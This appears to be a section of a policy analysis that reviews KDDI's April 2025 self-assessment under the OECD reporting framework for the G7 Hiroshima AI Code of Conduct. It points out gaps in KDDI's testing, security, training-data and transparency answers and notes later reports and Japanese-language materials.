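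The statement also falls short of the guidelines' accountability principle, under which companies regularly explain to customers and others how far they have put the common principles into practice. The appendix includes a checklist and a worksheet for this kind of review. The worksheet has spaces for the preparer, the checker, the person responsible and the date of the last review. KDDI could publish a completed worksheet for one service, such as Buffmee, without disclosing source code or trade secrets. Readers could then see which recommendations KDDI had followed and who had checked them.

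## KDDI's 2025 report under the G7 Hiroshima Process

KDDI has published one long self-assessment of its AI governance, written for an international audience. In April 2025 it answered 39 questions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, about how it applies the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The answers include details missing from KDDI's nine principles and risk management page, such as how ELYZA filters its training data. In several answers, KDDI admits it had no relevant measures in place.

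### The Code of Conduct and its questionnaire

The Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 group of large economies. That October the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The wording is loose enough that a company can reasonably claim to follow the Code without meeting any particular standard. For example, companies should take "appropriate measures" against risks and use watermarks "where technically feasible".

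The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies were adopting the Code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the result opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. KDDI answered the original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which has seven sections:

1. **Risk identification and evaluation:** how the company classifies risks, looks for them and tests its systems.
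2. **Risk management and information security:** what it does about those risks, and how it protects data, copyright and models.
3. **Transparency reporting:** what it publishes about its systems' abilities, limits and training data.
4. **Organisational governance and incident management:** how it sets policies, trains staff and handles incidents.
5. **Content authentication and provenance:** how people can tell that they are using AI or looking at its output.
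6. **Research and investment:** what it spends effort on to make AI safer.
7. **Human and global interests:** how its AI work benefits society.

According to the disclaimer in the OECD's *Browse Reports*, the OECD doesn't review or verify submissions before publishing them, and taking part doesn't certify compliance with the Code. Companies only confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) examined 20 of the reports for the OECD, but only by comparing what companies had submitted.

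The reports still have some value, because a false public statement could embarrass a company in front of clients and regulators, and because every company answers the same questions, which makes an evasive answer easier to notice. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) encourages companies to write "Not yet implemented" where that applies, and KDDI did so on a few points.

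### A newer report from October 2026

The OECD published KDDI's first report on 18 April 2025. KDDI appears to have been the first Japanese organisation to submit a report, based on the order in which Ema and colleagues list the participants. The OECD expects companies to update their reports every year and may remove outdated ones.

The OECD lists a second KDDI report, which covers the second quarter of 2026 and was published on 2 October 2026. NTT and Rakuten also have new reports on the list, but SoftBank had only its 2025 report there at the end of November. KDDI deserves some credit for continuing to report voluntarily. The answers discussed below describe KDDI in April 2025, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

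KDDI probably used a different form for its second report. MIC dates version 2.0 of the framework to 28 May 2026. This version has the same seven sections but mixes multiple-choice questions with written answers, which makes it harder to respond with information the question didn't ask for, as KDDI did several times in 2025.

### KDDI's answers beside the eleven actions

| Action in the Code | What KDDI reported in April 2025 | What was missing |
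|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life | A checklist at the planning stage, interviews, and tests in an isolated environment | Test results and any description of red-teaming |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | Security monitoring, and internal rules that cover all systems | Measures against misuse of AI in particular |
| 3. Publish systems' capabilities, limits and proper uses | Public terms of use for services open to everyone | The abilities and limits of any named model |
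| 4. Share information and report incidents | Exchanges with public bodies and industry groups | An example of an AI incident it had shared |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance policies | The nine principles, a security policy and a privacy policy | The AIA and the AI Development Guidelines |
| 6. Invest in security | ISO/IEC 27001 certification and reviews at least once a year | Specific protection for model weights |
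| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | Research on watermarks and on detecting machine translation | Any tool in use |
| 8. Prioritise research on risks | KDDI Research's work on security, misinformation and robustness | How much KDDI spends on it |
| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | Drones for emergencies and a sleep function for mobile base stations | Measured benefits |
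| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | Use of Japanese, EU and US frameworks | Any contribution to writing standards |
| 11. Control input data and protect personal data and intellectual property | PIAs before launch, and ELYZA's filtering and copyright rules | The sources of the training data |

KDDI reports something under every action in the Code. Its report is strongest on general information security, which a phone company needs whether or not it uses AI, and weakest on the AI models themselves. It doesn't describe the abilities or limits of any model, although KDDI owns a company that develops AI models.

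In its answer to the first question, about classifying risks, KDDI did not indicate which uses it would refuse. NTT (2025) listed its risk levels as "unacceptable", "high" and "limited", and prohibits uses it classes as "unacceptable".

### Checking plans and testing systems

The best new information in KDDI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is about a checklist that KDDI uses when planning an AI system. The checklist gives concrete examples of AI risks, and staff assess whether the planned system has them. KDDI also provides examples of suitable tests for each item. The checklist is much more practical than the nine principles because it gives teams specific risks to look for and ways to test for them.

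KDDI hasn't published the checklist, so outsiders can't tell how many risks it covers or whether the tests are compulsory. The checklist is probably part of the AIA, since KDDI carries out both during planning, but KDDI doesn't say so.

The OECD also asked how companies test whether a system is ready to leave the development stage, and gave the example of red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. KDDI answered that "internal auditors" hold interviews based on the checklist responses from the planning phase, and that it consults its advisory board as needed. An interview about a plan could reveal that nobody has thought about a chatbot giving wrong answers, but neither step tests the finished system to measure how often it does so.

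KDDI may well do red-teaming. Elsewhere in the report, it describes testing systems before launch and whenever necessary, in an environment isolated from its commercial one. This is sensible because a failure there can't reach customers. But KDDI doesn't describe what it tests for or what result would stop a launch. A 2026 account by KDDI staff of how they evaluated Buffmee has far more on testing, which suggests the company could have given a better answer.

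It is also unclear who the "internal auditors" are. If they belong to the Internal Audit Division, someone independent of the AI platform group questions project teams before launch. That would be a strength, although the division might later have to audit a process it had taken part in. The phrase could also be a loose translation for the secretariat, security and legal staff who carry out the AIA, in which case the interviews would add no independent scrutiny. KDDI could clarify this by naming the department.

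### Security and reports of flaws

KDDI reviews its security measures at least once a year, adds what it learns about AI threats to its internal rules, and holds ISO/IEC 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages information security in general. An outside body grants the certification, so it is one of the few items in the report that don't depend only on KDDI's word, but it doesn't show that a particular AI model resists attack.

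KDDI gave only general answers to two of the OECD's security questions. When asked about protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it), KDDI replied that it classifies information assets by importance and protects them accordingly. To a question about programmes for detecting insider threats, it replied that it detects threats through security monitoring. Both answers could cover what the OECD asked about, but neither mentions weights or insiders.

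Anyone can report a vulnerability or an incident through KDDI's public contact form. KDDI said it had no reward scheme for people who report flaws responsibly. Rewards aren't essential, since many researchers report flaws without them. A bigger concern is that KDDI offers only this general inquiry form. A report that a chatbot can be tricked into revealing customer data needs to reach a specialist quickly, and KDDI doesn't explain how it would. KDDI also doesn't mention a promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith, an option listed in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

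KDDI shares information about vulnerabilities and incidents with public institutions and industry associations, whether or not AI is involved. It also belongs to the AI Governance Association, a Japanese industry group, and cites this membership in its answers on reducing risks, sharing the results of risk evaluations and educating the public. Membership shows that KDDI takes part in the discussion, but it is weak evidence of all three activities without an example of something KDDI told the group or changed afterwards.

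### ELYZA's training data

ELYZA automatically excludes offensive, discriminatory and sexual content from the data it uses. People then remove other harmful content, following a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry body that develops tests for AI. ELYZA also has guidelines to make its models' responses sensitive to gender and minorities. KDDI calls these "objectives" that ELYZA is focused on. It gives no figures for how much data ELYZA removes or how its models behave afterwards.

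The OECD asked about data quality and harmful bias, and filtering solves only part of that. A collection of polite texts can still describe most engineers as men and most nurses as women, and a model trained on it may repeat the pattern. To find this kind of bias, ELYZA would need to test the model's answers or check who appears in the data, and KDDI doesn't mention either.

On copyright, ELYZA signs licensing agreements and doesn't use data from pages that a website's robots.txt file tells automated programs not to collect. The rule is clear, and website owners could partly check whether ELYZA follows it by looking at their own access records. But it protects only owners who have set up the file, and it may not help when someone else has copied their work to another site. If ELYZA starts from a model that another company trained, the rule also doesn't cover the data that company used.

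KDDI was much less open about where training data comes from. When asked whether it provides information about the sources, it answered that it "provides data only when necessary" and leaves out trade secrets and private information. This barely addresses the question, since a company can name broad types of source, such as licensed news archives or public websites, without handing over the data or revealing trade secrets.

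KDDI wrote this answer sixteen months before the Japanese government's August 2026 principles on disclosure, so it isn't evidence of whether KDDI follows them. The answer was thin by the standard of the OECD's newer form, whose options include publishing "model cards" (short documents about a model's training data and limits) and excluding material from websites known for large-scale piracy. ELYZA could have ticked the form's option on robots.txt in 2025, but KDDI didn't mention model cards or excluding piracy websites.

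### Labels, terms of use and security research

In April 2025, KDDI used no watermarks or other labels on AI-generated content. Its subsidiary KDDI Research was studying watermarks that identify where an image came from. For text, KDDI cited a 2021 paper on detecting machine translation. The method translates a passage into another language and back, then measures how similar the result is to the original. The paper predates current chatbots and concerns translation, so it doesn't show that KDDI could recognise an article or scam message written by one.

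KDDI publishes terms of use for services open to the public. For other advanced AI systems, it shares the terms only with "actual users", presumably mostly business customers. The Code's third action concerns what a system can do, where it fails and what people shouldn't use it for. KDDI could publish that information and still keep prices and liability terms confidential, as is normal in business. Under this policy, someone whose bank or city office used a KDDI system had no obvious way to look up its limits.

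KDDI's research on AI security is better documented. On 26 March 2025, about three weeks before the report came out, KDDI and KDDI Research opened a website called AI Security Portal. According to KDDI's *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* (2025), the site uses a language model to sort information about AI security so that people can look up the latest findings. It grew out of KDDI Research's part in national projects to organise the field. The site is also useful to other companies, and because anyone can visit it, it is easier to verify than most of KDDI's answers in the report. It doesn't show whether KDDI's own product teams apply the findings.

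### Errors in the report, and which ones matter

KDDI used generative AI to draft its answers. Koichi Takagi, a KDDI technology specialist, writes in the handbook by Ema and colleagues that staff gave a model the questions and had it draft answers from public sources "within seconds". People then checked the text, and an executive approved it. Using public sources kept confidential material out of the drafts, but such drafts can easily repeat outdated information. There is no evidence that the model caused the problems described below, and KDDI's reviewers could have corrected them either way.

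The simplest error is that KDDI attributes the AI Guidelines for Business to MIC and MEXT, the education ministry, instead of MIC and METI, the economy ministry. The mistake has no practical consequence because KDDI links to the right guidelines.

KDDI also cites its February 2022 presentation to MIC as evidence for its answers on staff training and current research. The training answer is probably still true, given the responsible AI courses at KDDI DX University. But the slides predate ChatGPT, so they can't show that staff have learned to handle generative AI. The new portal, which KDDI cited in other answers, was better evidence for the research answer.

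KDDI's omission of the AIA, its main procedure for applying the nine principles, matters more because it made the company's governance look less developed than it was. A foreign client who read only the OECD report would learn about a checklist and some interviews, but not that KDDI has a named review process or which office runs it.

The OECD asked KDDI what mechanisms it has for telling people that they are dealing with AI. KDDI pointed to its accountability principle, one of its nine, and wrote that accountability "encompasses the important aspect of disclosing the use of AI". This answer is misleading in a way that could affect customers. KDDI is free to interpret its own principle this way, and the interpretation is a good one, but customers can't find it in the published principle, which doesn't mention disclosure. The interpretation also isn't a mechanism, such as a notice at the start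 of a chat.

KDDI could fix this by adding a sentence to principle 8 that commits the group to telling people when they are talking to an AI system.

### Kei Narihira's advice and what KDDI has published since

At a meeting in March 2025, a month before the report came out, Kei Narihira pointed out some of its weaknesses. Takagi also attended.

One was the risk of unpredictable interactions with corporate clients' AI systems. For example, a KDDI chatbot could pass a wrong stock figure to a client's ordering system, which would then buy unneeded goods, even though each system might have passed its own review. KDDI's April report contains nothing on this risk, although the ninth of its principles covers risks from connected systems. The OECD has since added an option on interactions among AI agents, with a follow-up question on how the company monitors them.

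KDDI also largely didn't address the advice to report problems from live services back to planners and developers. It ticked "yes" when the OECD asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, but didn't explain how those reports reach the people who design the next system. Adding each serious incident to the planning checklist would be an easy way to inform them.

Narihira also thought that international reporting was important, but that it was equally vital to present the information in forms that people in Japan can easily understand. The OECD report doesn't do this because it is in English, follows a questionnaire written for developers, and often refers readers to another document for the substance.

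At the time, KDDI replied only in general terms, and it doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point response since. Some later material helps Japanese readers. In July 2025 山崎, who had attended the meeting, presented slides in Japanese that separate AI governance from privacy and data governance. The slides are clearer about responsibility than the OECD report, but they explain how KDDI is organised, not how any of its services treats customers. In September 2026 KDDI Research added to its Japanese website an interview about building a society where people can use AI with confidence.

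KDDI has also agreed to do more of this work abroad. *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) of a one-year plan by supporters of the Hiroshima Process, lists KDDI among the organisations that will share information on AI governance and transparency through seminars and websites. Customers in Japan would probably find it more useful to have a short page in Japanese on one familiar service, explaining what the AI does, what it often gets wrong, and how to reach a person.
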